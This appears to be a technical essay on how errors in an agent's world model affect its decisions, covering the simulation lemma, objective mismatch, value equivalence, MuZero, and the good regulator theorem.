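*Tempered updating* makes an agent learn more cautiously. It takes the probability that each model assigns to an observation and raises it to a power below one. With a power of 0.1, the coin-watcher's odds after a lead of ten heads are 1.5 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. This prevents unjustified confidence, but an agent with a good model needs ten times as much data to reach the same odds. Tempering doesn't help the pessimist, which has no data on B to temper. The optimist still ends up at 0.75, but takes longer to get there.

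An agent can also check whether its model predicts the data well enough. After 100 trials of B with 60 successes, the optimist should notice a problem, because its model predicted 75 and the shortfall is about 3.5 standard deviations. But the optimist's error was harmless. The pessimist only picks A, whose success rate it knows, so it passes every check. To find its mistake, it has to try B even though doing so is a waste according to its model. If B's rate really were 0.45, it would get five fewer successes on average from 100 such trials than from picking A. The instructor could find her mistake without new experiments by plotting second performances against first ones, since her model predicts a rising line for each kind of feedback and the data would be flat. A failed check doesn't identify a better model, so someone still has to propose one.

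Finally, an agent can plan for the worst case in a set of models. Suppose it considers any success rate for B between 0.45 and 0.75 possible. If it maximises its worst-case success rate, it chooses A, which guarantees a success rate of 0.5, but it loses the same 0.1 per trial as the pessimist. This choice is also Bayes-optimal for an agent certain that B's rate is 0.45. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) explains the general connection between worst-case and Bayes-optimal choices through the proof of the complete class theorem, which treats the decision as a game against an adversary who chooses the world.

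The agent could instead minimise its worst-case regret. Choosing A could give it a regret of up to 0.25 per trial, if B's rate is 0.75, while choosing B could give it at most 0.05, so it would choose B. Both guarantees hold only if the true rate is in the set. If B succeeded 30 per cent of the time, this agent's regret would be 0.2 per trial, four times its supposed maximum, until it revised the set.

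## How much performance does a model error cost?

The size of a model's error doesn't determine how much reward an agent loses. In the two-option problem, the closest estimates available to the pessimist and the optimist were both off by 0.15, but only the pessimist lost any reward. We can prove an upper limit on the loss from an error of a given size, but for an agent that looks far ahead, this limit can exceed the most the agent could possibly lose. Many agents lose much less than the limit, often because they keep observing the results of their actions.

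### The simulation lemma

The standard limit of this kind in reinforcement learning is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out its proof and its weaknesses. In the lemma, a model's error for a given state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the true ones over all next states, the same measure we used to compare merged states. Treating a grip that always succeeds as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time is therefore again an error of 0.02.

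Suppose that this error is at most ε for every state and action, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model has the rewards right. Take any fixed policy, and let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's true value and its value according to the model. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state. The model can get this expected value wrong in two ways:

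- It can put probability on the wrong states. An error of ε means that at most ε/2 of the probability is in the wrong place. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the expected value by at most ε/[2(1 − γ)].
- It can misjudge how good the next states are, by at most D.

Putting these together gives

D ≤ γ × [ε/(2(1 − γ)) + D]

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/[2(1 − γ)²]

A planning agent uses the model to compare policies. At worst, the model undervalues the best policy by D and overvalues the policy the agent chooses by D, so the agent loses at most twice D:

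loss ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the upper limit on lost reward is 1.8 out of a possible total of 10. For γ = 0.99, the limit is 198, which is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 100.

1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It appears squared because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to be wrong and also lets each error lose more reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards are less serious. If the model had the transitions right but every reward wrong by 0.02, the agent would lose at most 4 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. Wei's regret bound for active-inference planners comes from an extension of the same lemma.

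### Why the lemma describes a worst case

Part of the excess comes from the proof. It lets the model misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step, even after the model has already misplaced nearly all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the model and the environment still agree on. After t steps, this is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With ε = 0.02, at least 13 per cent is still in the right place after 200 steps, whereas simply adding up the errors would put 200 per cent in the wrong place. Their limit on D, when the rewards are correct, is

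D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − ε/2)]

An example proves that no smaller limit on D is possible. In it, the model wrongly expects the agent to slip from a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step into one that gives no reward.

A similar mistake can cause a large planning loss. Suppose a robot can work in one of two rooms and earns a reward of 1 per step until its wheels jam permanently. In the first room, the wheels never jam, but the model estimates a 1 per cent chance of jamming at each step. In the second room, the true chance is 1 per cent per step, but the model's estimate is zero. The robot therefore chooses the second room. The table compares its loss with the limits for ε = 0.02.

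| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Limit on planning loss from the simulation lemma | 1.8 | 198 |
| Limit on planning loss from Lobel and Parr's bound, doubled | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Loss from choosing the wrong room | 0.83 | 49.7 |

At γ = 0.99, errors of one percentage point make the robot lose half its possible reward. The limit for long horizons is therefore high partly because small errors can cause large losses, not only because the mathematics is loose.

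But most model errors aren't arranged so badly. The corridor robot with the dry-floor model has an error of 1.5 on tile 6, for which the lemma's formula gives a maximum loss of 135, but the robot never lost more than 0.095. The model is wrong on only one tile, where it confuses staying on tile 6 with reaching tile 7, which are worth 0.62 and 0.9. A model comes close to the limit only if it is wrong throughout the agent's time in the environment, it confuses very good states with very bad ones, and its errors make a bad plan look better than a good one.

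Learned models also rarely have the same error everywhere. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that measures the model's error on data collected by a particular policy. The limit then includes another term for how much the agent's new policy differs from that policy.

### Predicting a long process

*Compounding error* is the build-up of small mistakes when an agent feeds a model's predictions back into it to look further ahead. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for AI agents that write machine-learning programs. These agents normally run each candidate program and keep the best, but a run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict the outcome instead.

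Lee and colleagues treat a run as a chain of H stages, such as preparing the data, training and evaluation, that ends in a score between 0 and 1. If the agent's model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability at each stage, the score it predicts for a program is off by at most Hδ, plus any error in judging the final result. This limit grows in proportion to the number of stages, not its square, because the program is scored once at the end instead of rewarded at every stage. With δ = 0.01 and no judging error, the predicted score is off by at most 0.1 after 10 stages. The agent can lose at most 0.2 by choosing the wrong program, and it loses nothing if the best program is more than 0.2 better than the next. After 50 stages, the limit on the loss is 1, which is the full range of scores.

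In practice, the predictions are often wrong. Lee and colleagues cite tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 picked the better of two programs 61.5 and 58.8 per cent of the time. In their own experiments, a fast selector that was right on 56 per cent of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents they tried it in. A selector that beats a coin toss can still do harm if the agent treats its guesses as measurements. The agent then discards good programs and builds on bad ones, and it can't discover the mistake until it runs something. (Lee and colleagues' remedy is to train a model to choose the winner directly, which raises the separate question of what a model should learn to predict.)

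### What feedback corrects

An agent that observes the result of every action can often manage with a poor model. Suppose it wants to bring a position x to zero, and each command u changes the position by exactly u:

x′ = x + u

The agent believes that the change is b̂u, where b̂ is its estimate of how strong its actions are. It therefore chooses u = −x/b̂, expecting to reach zero in one step. What actually happens is

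x′ = (1 − 1/b̂)x

so every step multiplies the position by 1 − 1/b̂. The table shows what happens from a starting position of 8. The cost is the sum of the squared positions, which is 64 for an agent with the correct model.

| Believed strength b̂ | Multiplier | Successive positions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 21.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 8, 0.73, 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 8, 0 | 0 |
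| 0.9 | −0.11 | 8, −0.89, 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 8, −5.3, 3.6, −2.4 | 51.2 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | No limit |

With b̂ = 2, the agent overestimates its strength, so its commands are too weak. At each step it wrongly predicts that it will land on zero, but it gets there eventually because it measures its position again after each step. If it instead planned every step at the start and never measured again, it would move to 4 and stay there.

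With b̂ = 0.4, the agent's commands are too strong, and it overshoots by more each time. Its estimate is off by 0.6, while the successful agent's is off by 1, so the direction of the error matters more than its size. Feedback eventually brings the agent to zero with any overestimate, but never with an estimate of 0.5 or less.

### Small errors in linear systems

In this example, a nearly correct estimate adds very little to the cost. An estimate of 1.01 adds 0.006 and an estimate of 1.02 adds 0.025, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost. A slightly wrong command adds little because the correct command minimises the cost, and the cost curve is almost flat near its minimum.

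Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove this for a wide class of systems. *Certainty equivalence* means fitting a model to data and then designing the controller as if the model were exactly right. *Linear-quadratic control* covers systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus random noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and command. Mania and colleagues show that a small error ε in the model's coefficients changes the controller by an amount proportional to ε, and that the extra cost is quadratic in this change, so it grows as ε².

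Errors in a model fitted to N data points typically shrink as 1/√N, like errors in an average, so 100 times as much data makes the error about a tenth as large and the extra cost about a hundredth as large. Mania and colleagues also prove a version of the result for systems where the controller has to estimate the state from noisy sensors.

The result holds only if the model error is small enough. Dean and colleagues designed a robust controller that allows for errors in the model. Its guarantee covers larger errors, but the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε. The robust controller is therefore the safer choice when the model is rough, but treating the model as true works better once the model is good.

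### Controllers with thin safety margins

A control system's *gain margin* is how far an actuator's real strength can differ from its assumed strength before the system becomes unstable. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle proved that an optimal controller combined with an optimal estimator of the system's state has no guaranteed gain margin, so even a small error in the assumed strength may make the system unstable.

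His example is an unstable system with two state variables and one noisy sensor. The design depends on q, the penalty for letting the state stray from zero, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than assumed by more than the fraction

1/[(2 + √(4 + q))(2 + √(4 + σ))]

For q = σ = 60, the margin is 1 per cent, and larger values of q and σ can make it arbitrarily small. The estimator contributes to the problem because it uses the assumed strength to predict the effect of each command. If that strength is wrong, the controller acts on a wrong estimate of the state.

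Doyle's result is compatible with the one by Mania and colleagues. Mania and colleagues show that a particular system's loss grows with the square of the error ε as long as the error stays below some limit. Both that limit and the constant that multiplies ε² depend on the system. Doyle shows that no single limit works for every system. Each version of his example tolerates some error, but the tolerance approaches zero as q and σ increase. Mania and colleagues make the same point when they compare the results.

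Other systems tolerate much larger model errors. Suppose the controller for x′ = x + u has to estimate x from a noisy sensor, and all the penalties and noise variances are 1. The system stays stable even when the actuator is three times as strong as the controller's model specifies. The guarantee from Mania and colleagues covers only errors below about 1 in 39,000 for this system. Their theorem describes how the loss grows when the error is small, but it isn't a practical guide to how much error a controller can tolerate.

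Engineers therefore have to check each design. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that a controller of this kind may work very well at the assumed actuator strength but become unstable when the real strength is 10 per cent higher or lower. They advise students to use the time saved by the automatic design method to verify the result.

### Planning less far ahead

An agent with a poor model can perform better by giving less weight to distant rewards when it plans. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate a model from limited data. Such an agent can plan with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it.

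A short horizon helps because it reduces *overfitting*, the mistake of treating chance patterns in the data as real. Suppose a robot can take a nearby reward of 0.6 or choose one of 100 long routes, each with a 50% chance of a reward of 1. It has tried each route five times. By luck, about three of the routes will have succeeded every time. A robot that plans far ahead picks one of these and expects a reward of 1, but gets 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 that a short-sighted robot takes.

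Jiang and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, given fixed rewards. If the planning discount factor is zero, only immediate rewards matter, so there is just one such policy unless two actions tie. As the discount factor rises, this number grows or stays the same. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, it can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

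They also prove an upper limit on the agent's loss, with two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as the planning discount factor rises towards the true one. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which grows with the planning discount factor and shrinks with more data. The limit is too loose for an engineer to use in choosing a horizon. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, the first part alone is 90 out of a possible 100. But the limit does predict that an intermediate horizon will be best, and that the best horizon will get longer as the data increase.

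Experiments supported both predictions. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the agents between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning averaged well below 0.99 for every amount of data. It rose as the agents got more data, both on average and in almost every individual environment.

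They found the same pattern in RockSample, the rock-collecting task, where the planner had a correct model but could simulate only a limited number of futures. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Limited computation can therefore have the same effect as limited data, because in both cases the agent chooses between plans using noisy estimates.

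An engineer can choose a horizon by holding back some of the data. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them and scored the resulting policy on a model fitted to the third. They repeated this for each part and each candidate discount factor. The chosen factor did nearly as well as the best fixed one at every amount of data, though models fitted to small samples can give biased scores.

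A shorter planning horizon doesn't help with every model error. It would not help the light-seeking vehicle get around a sheet of glass. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may also never give up reward now for a larger reward later, even when it needs to.

### Improving a policy with a crude model

If an agent can try its policy in the real environment, it can use the results to correct its plans without first building an accurate model. *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) presents a method for doing this. The agent runs its current policy in the real system to measure how well it works. It then shifts the model's predictions to match what happened in that trial, and uses the shifted model only to work out which small change to the policy would help.

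Suppose a robot has to throw a ball into a bin 12 metres away. Its model says that each unit of effort adds 4 metres to the throw. In reality, each unit adds 2 metres, and the ball travels 2 metres even with no effort. The robot first throws with 3 units of effort, expecting 12 metres, and the ball lands at 8. If the robot relied on its model alone, it would keep making the same throw.

With the correction, the model starts from the observed 8 metres. It still predicts that each extra unit of effort adds 4 metres, so the robot adds 1 unit to make up the missing 4. The ball lands at 10 metres. The next correction adds half a unit and the ball lands at 11 metres, and the one after that brings it to 11.5. The error halves with each throw, although the robot never learns the true effect of its effort.

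This works for the same reason as the feedback example with b̂ = 2, except that the correction comes between trials instead of between steps, and it can fail in the same way. If the model predicted that each unit of effort added less than 1 metre, the robot would overcorrect by more with each throw. Smaller changes after each throw would fix that. But if the model predicted that more effort shortened the throw, even small changes would make the throws worse.

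Abbeel and colleagues report that their method achieved near-optimal performance in a real system with only a crude model and a few real trials. The approach depends on being able to run those trials safely. A robot that might permanently jam its wheels on its first attempt needs to start with a model that predicts jams correctly.

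## Can a less accurate model lead to better actions?

A less accurate model can lead to better actions if its errors don't affect the agent's choices. Suppose an environment has 100 binary features, and an agent presses one of two buttons at each turn. Each button sets all 100 features, but only one feature determines the reward, and only one button gives it the right value. A *broad* model predicts the other 99 features perfectly but always gets this one backwards. A *narrow* model predicts this feature correctly and the rest at random.

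The broad model gets 1 per cent of its predictions wrong, and the narrow model gets 49.5 per cent wrong on average. But an agent with the broad model always presses the wrong button, while an agent with the narrow model always presses the right one. The error measure in the simulation lemma is nearly the same for both models because it compares probabilities of complete states. The broad model never predicts the complete state correctly and the narrow model almost never does, so both errors are at or near the maximum.

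A model that got all 100 features right would lead to the same choices as the narrow model, so ignorance of the other 99 features doesn't help the agent. The trade-off arises only when limited data, memory or training time forces an agent to get some things wrong.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this idea with models that had the same total error but spread it differently across the parts of the state. Error on the parts that affected decisions had a rank correlation of −0.84 with planning success, where −1 would mean that models with less error always did better. The correlation for total error was −0.25. Two models whose total errors differed by 1 per cent succeeded 97 and 37 per cent of the time. However, holding total error fixed was bound to weaken its correlation with success, so −0.25 may understate how useful total error is for comparing ordinary models.

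### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually train a model to make the transitions in their data as probable as possible, then have a planner use the model to maximise reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the gap between these aims *objective mismatch*. They collected 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it.

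Models that better predicted data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but prediction accuracy on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward. This is probably because expert data come mostly from the states that a successful agent visits, so they give more weight to the errors that affect reward.

Lambert and colleagues also followed cart-pole models through training. Reward peaked long before training ended, while accuracy on held-out data was still improving slowly at the end. An engineer who kept the most accurate version would therefore have missed the one that balanced the pole best.

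In another experiment, they took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. They found a version that predicted slightly better than the original but earned only 98. This shows that an accurate model can be bad for control, though ordinary training doesn't search for such models.

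As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But when they trained the model only on points very close to the path, performance fell, because an agent that strays from the path has to be able to get back. The method also requires someone to know a good path in advance, which is often what the agent is supposed to find.

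More recent work has found the same mismatch in LeWorldModel, which learns from camera images and predicts a compressed representation of the next one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of this model on a simulated task called TwoRoom. The version with the best one-step predictions was the worst planner for distant goals. The paper suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to choose extreme actions. However, the versions also differed in how much history they used, and the paper warns that three versions are too few to rule this out as the cause.

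A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the problem to the planner. The agent reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away, and the paper argues that the model already had the information needed to do as well on the distant goals. If so, the accurate versions did badly at long range because the planner optimised the wrong quantity, and engineers should change that quantity instead of using a less accurate model.

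### How planners exploit model errors

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose plans that the model overvalues. Suppose a delivery robot's model has the correct value for 999 of 1,000 routes, none of them worth more than 0.8. The last route ends at a locked door and is worth nothing, but the model assigns it a value of 1. The model's average error is only 0.001, yet the planner chooses that route. If the model had instead assigned a value of 0 to a route worth 0.5, the robot would have lost nothing, because it had better routes.

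Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, make the general point that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) demonstrates this directly. The researchers took a recorded transition and searched for a different action that, according to their model, better explained the recorded outcome. They found a nearby action with a much lower prediction error than the recorded action, but carrying it out could leave the system farther from that outcome.

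A robot that keeps learning will correct its mistake about the locked door after one trip. The danger is greater if engineers train the model on a fixed set of data and never update it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such systems need extra protection, such as a penalty that makes the planner pessimistic. The penalty makes the planner's estimates less accurate wherever the model is right, but it can improve the robot's actions by keeping it away from routes that the model wrongly rates as good.

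### A deliberately optimistic model

Inaccuracy can also be useful in the other direction. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy to maximise a single score. Apart from discounting terms, each step of an imagined future adds

ln r + ln (p/q)

where r is the reward, p is the true probability of the step and q is its probability in the model. The second term penalises the agent for relying on events that the model makes too likely. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the score never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected reward, whatever the model.

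The model that maximises this score is optimistic. It multiplies the true probability of each future by the reward that future would bring, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a machine pays 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, so it pays 1.5 on average. The optimistic model gives the larger payment a probability of 1/2, and an agent that treated this as the true probability would expect an average of 2. But the score for a payment of 3 is ln 3 + ln (0.25/0.5), and the score for a payment of 1 is ln 1 + ln (0.75/0.5). Both equal ln 1.5, the logarithm of the true average.

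Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the optimism helps the agent explore, since its imagined experience contains more successes to learn from. In practice the agent doesn't know p, so a classifier has to estimate the ratio by learning to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. An algorithm loosely based on the score performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks with hard-to-find rewards. This is a stronger case for a false model than the button example because the false probabilities themselves are meant to help, although they are safe only because the score corrects for them.

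### Matching values instead of transitions

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to solve objective mismatch and found four approaches. *Distribution correction* adjusts for the difference between the training data and the situations the agent will meet. *Control as inference* trains both the model and the policy by solving a single probability problem. *Differentiable planning* makes the planner part of the network, so training can adjust the model to improve the final result. *Value equivalence*, the most common approach, requires the model to be right only about the values a planner will compute.

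Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this precisely. Planners evaluate a policy π by repeatedly applying the *Bellman operator*, which takes a value function v and updates the value of each state:

(T v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a that π chooses and the next states s′ that follow. A model has a version of this operator that uses its own rewards and transition probabilities. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of value functions if both versions give the same result for every policy and value function in those sets.

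For example, suppose a lift takes a robot to the ground floor or the second floor with equal probability, and the robot's value function assigns values of 0, 1 and 2 to the ground, first and second floors. A model in which the lift always stops at the first floor is wrong about every trip, but it still gives the correct expected value of 1. So does any model that makes the ground and second floors equally likely.

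Suppose the model must also match a value function that assigns 1 to the second floor and 0 to the others. The true expected value is 0.5, but the first-floor model gives 0. Only the true probabilities match both value functions. Adding a value function that doubled the original values would not rule out any more models, because any model that matches the original also matches its double.

Grimm and colleagues work out how quickly the choice of models narrows. If there are S states and A actions, and the model must match k independent value functions under m independent policies, the number of ways in which its transition probabilities can still vary is at most

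S × (SA − mk)

With 10 states and 2 actions, an unrestricted model has 180 probabilities that can vary freely. Matching five value functions under two policies, one for each action, leaves at most 100 of them free. Matching ten leaves none, so only the true transition function qualifies. An agent whose model is too simple to represent that function therefore cannot match all ten.

Standard training picks the model that makes the data most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when models must be simple, this model may not match the required values even if another simple model could match them all exactly. They then compared standard training with training for value equivalence in small simulated tasks, including cart-pole, a four-room navigation task and a game of catching a falling object. They limited the models' complexity and used data from an agent that acted at random. Models trained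 for value equivalence led to better policies, and the advantage was largest when the limits were tightest.

### How MuZero plans without predicting observations

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. It plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by searching through possible moves. It learns its own model, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero used a correct one. MuZero converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers. Its model uses this list and a possible move to compute a new list and predict the reward. Another part of the network uses each list to predict how good the position is and which moves the search will favour.

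To train the model, MuZero replays part of a real game inside it, using the moves it actually made. At each step, it compares three predictions with targets:

- The predicted reward should match the reward MuZero received.
- The predicted value should match the rewards MuZero collected over the next few steps, plus its search's estimate of what would follow.
- The predicted policy should match how often the search tried each move.

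MuZero's training does not compare the list of numbers with the next board or screen, so the transition function has no explicit target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that reducing a variant of MuZero's training error also reduces a value-equivalence error for the policy that collects the data.

A planner needs more than that, because it has to recognise policies that are better than its current one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model can do this, using 30 agents trained on cart-pole, 30 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For MuZero's own policy, the model's value predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons but got worse over longer ones. They were also worse for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to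 take. In cart-pole and lunar landing, models from early in training gave very inaccurate value predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues then ran the search with the learned model but without the learned policy's suggestions about which moves to try. This worked to some extent in cart-pole but failed completely in lunar landing and Breakout. With the suggestions, searching with the learned model improved on the policy alone in cart-pole and lunar landing, though much less than searching with the true model. The policy seems to keep the search to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

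These experiments are a harder test of the model than MuZero's normal search, because He and colleagues also replaced its learned value estimates with random play inside the model. All three environments were also deterministic. Still, the results show that training for value equivalence doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model, and that an agent can play well with a model that couldn't help it find a very different way of playing.

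### Predicting the winner instead of the run

An agent can even skip predicting what will happen. Lee and colleagues, who studied how wrong predictions of a program's run can mislead an agent, propose a *World Reward Model*. It reads two programs and estimates which will score higher, without predicting how either will run.

Fitting a model to a program's whole run can lead an agent to choose the worse program. Suppose a program's log has one entry for success and ten for irrelevant details, and each entry is either 0 or 1. Program A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and its other entries are each 1 only 10 per cent of the time. Program B succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and its other entries are each 1 90 per cent of the time. If a simple model must use one probability for all 11 entries of a program, the best fit is about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B. An agent using this model always picks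 B, so its success rate is 50 percentage points lower than if it had picked A. If the same model is fitted only to the success entry, the agent picks A. It would also pick A using a model with separate probabilities for success and for the other entries, so the mistake comes from fitting irrelevant details with too simple a model.

Lee and colleagues also prove that predicting the run first can't beat the best possible direct choice, because the prediction uses only the task description and code that the agent already has. This result applies to ideal decision rules, so a real network may still choose better by working through the run step by step, much as a person may do better at arithmetic on paper. The theorem also doesn't cover running a program on a small sample of the data, which would provide new evidence.

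To test the idea, the researchers trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. It picked the better program in 79.4 per cent of 12,438 other pairs, up from 54.5 per cent before this training. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it was right 71.5 per cent of the time. They then used it in three agents that write machine-learning programs, in place of either running the candidate programs or asking a language model to judge them.

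| Agent | Score before | Score with ForeCritic | Average time before | Average time with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

Each agent attempted ten tasks once, so small differences in score mean little, but the time savings are large. The accuracy figures come from 26 tasks that all appeared in ForeCritic's training data, so they don't show how it would perform on a new kind of task. ForeCritic isn't a world model in the sense of predicting what happens after each action, so an agent couldn't use it to find out whether a program would run out of memory.

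### What the next task may need

A feature that a model leaves out for one task may matter in the next. In the button example, suppose that each new task depends on one of the 100 features, chosen at random. An agent with the broad model now chooses correctly in 99 per cent of tasks. An agent with the narrow model does so in only 50.5 per cent, because it has to guess unless the task depends on the one feature in its model. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the ranking of models with the same total error also changed from one task to another.

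The lift example shows the same for value equivalence. The first-floor model was good enough until the robot got a goal that depended on reaching the second floor. Each new goal can add value functions that the model must match, and with enough of them, only the true transition function matches them all. Whether success at many goals forces an agent to have an accurate model is a related question, but it needs a different proof. He and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict observations may help it generalise when data are scarce, because observations contain more information to learn from than rewards and values do, but they left this for future work.

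A model can safely leave out some details whatever the task. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how small a simulated world can be if researchers want to use it to test an AI agent they know nothing about. For every possible sequence of actions, the simulation must produce outcomes with the same probabilities as the real environment. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect those outcomes, such as the quantum physics of the floor under a robot.

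They describe a way to find the smallest model that an agent could keep up to date from its own experience. The method treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for what follows under every possible sequence of future actions. For example, the corridor robot that couldn't tell the tiles apart had the same belief state after one drive right from tile 6 as after two drives and no click. The smallest model doesn't need to distinguish these histories, because nothing the robot does later could reveal a difference.

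Rosas and colleagues prove that this model, the *ε-transducer*, is unique, and that any other model an agent could update in this way reduces to it once equivalent states are merged. Even smaller models sometimes exist, but they may use negative "probabilities", so researchers can't sample events from them or easily interpret their states. The results are theoretical and require the simulation to match the environment exactly. They also allow much less simplification than value equivalence does. The first-floor model of the lift fails if the robot can see which floor it is on, and a model of the button environment must get all 100 features right if the agent can see them.

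## Does doing one task well require a model?

The results on model errors assume that an agent has a model and describe how the model's errors affect its performance. Theorists have also argued in the other direction, from an agent's success at a task to the conclusion that it must have a model. For a single task, their theorems support a much weaker claim than the best-known slogan.

### The good regulator theorem

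The slogan comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In the paper, a regulator is something that responds to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady.

Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a regulator can heat the greenhouse, do nothing or cool it. Heating in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and cooling in hot weather always makes the greenhouse comfortable. Doing nothing in cold weather leaves it chilly. Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the outcome, which is its average surprise. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower entropy.

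A greenhouse controller might respond correctly to mild and hot weather but toss a coin in cold weather to decide whether to heat or do nothing. The greenhouse is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats in cold weather, the entropy falls to zero. More generally, if a regulator's random choice leads to different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common.

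An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system. It might still choose at random between two identical heaters, since both have the same effect. Conant and Ashby call this randomness unnecessary complexity. The theorem proves only that, without it, an optimal regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state.

The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, that state and action together determine the outcome, and that the probabilities of the states don't change. A later essay, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, allows the outcome to be partly random.

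Conant and Ashby concluded from this that designers of regulators have to build models, and that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. But they counted a regulator as a model whenever its actions depend on the system's state through a fixed mapping. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would qualify.

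*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator that ignores the system can also qualify. If a greenhouse were so well insulated that it stayed comfortable with the vents shut, a controller that never opened them would satisfy the theorem without having any information about the weather. The essay also notes that low entropy isn't enough to make a regulator useful, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would achieve it.

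### Adding memory and later tasks

Wentworth changes the problem so that the regulator must store information about an observation before it receives its task. It has to choose the best action in every possible task while storing as little information as possible.

Suppose a mouse sniffs a box in the morning. A faint smell means that the box holds cheese with probability 0.6, and a strong smell means 0.8. At noon the mouse can either open the box, where cheese is worth 1, or take a crumb. If the crumb is always worth 0.5, the mouse should open the box after either smell, so it doesn't need to remember the smell. If the crumb is sometimes worth 0.7, the mouse should take it at that value after a faint smell but not after a strong one, so it has to remember the smell.

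Suppose paw prints near the box would also make the probability 0.8. The mouse can store "paw prints" and "strong smell" as the same memory, because the best choice is the same after either, whatever the crumb is worth.

Wentworth proves the general version. If two observations should leave the regulator with different beliefs about the system, and at least one later task requires different actions under those beliefs, the memory must distinguish the observations. If two observations support the same beliefs, the smallest memory does not distinguish them. That memory therefore contains exactly the regulator's belief state, in some encoding.

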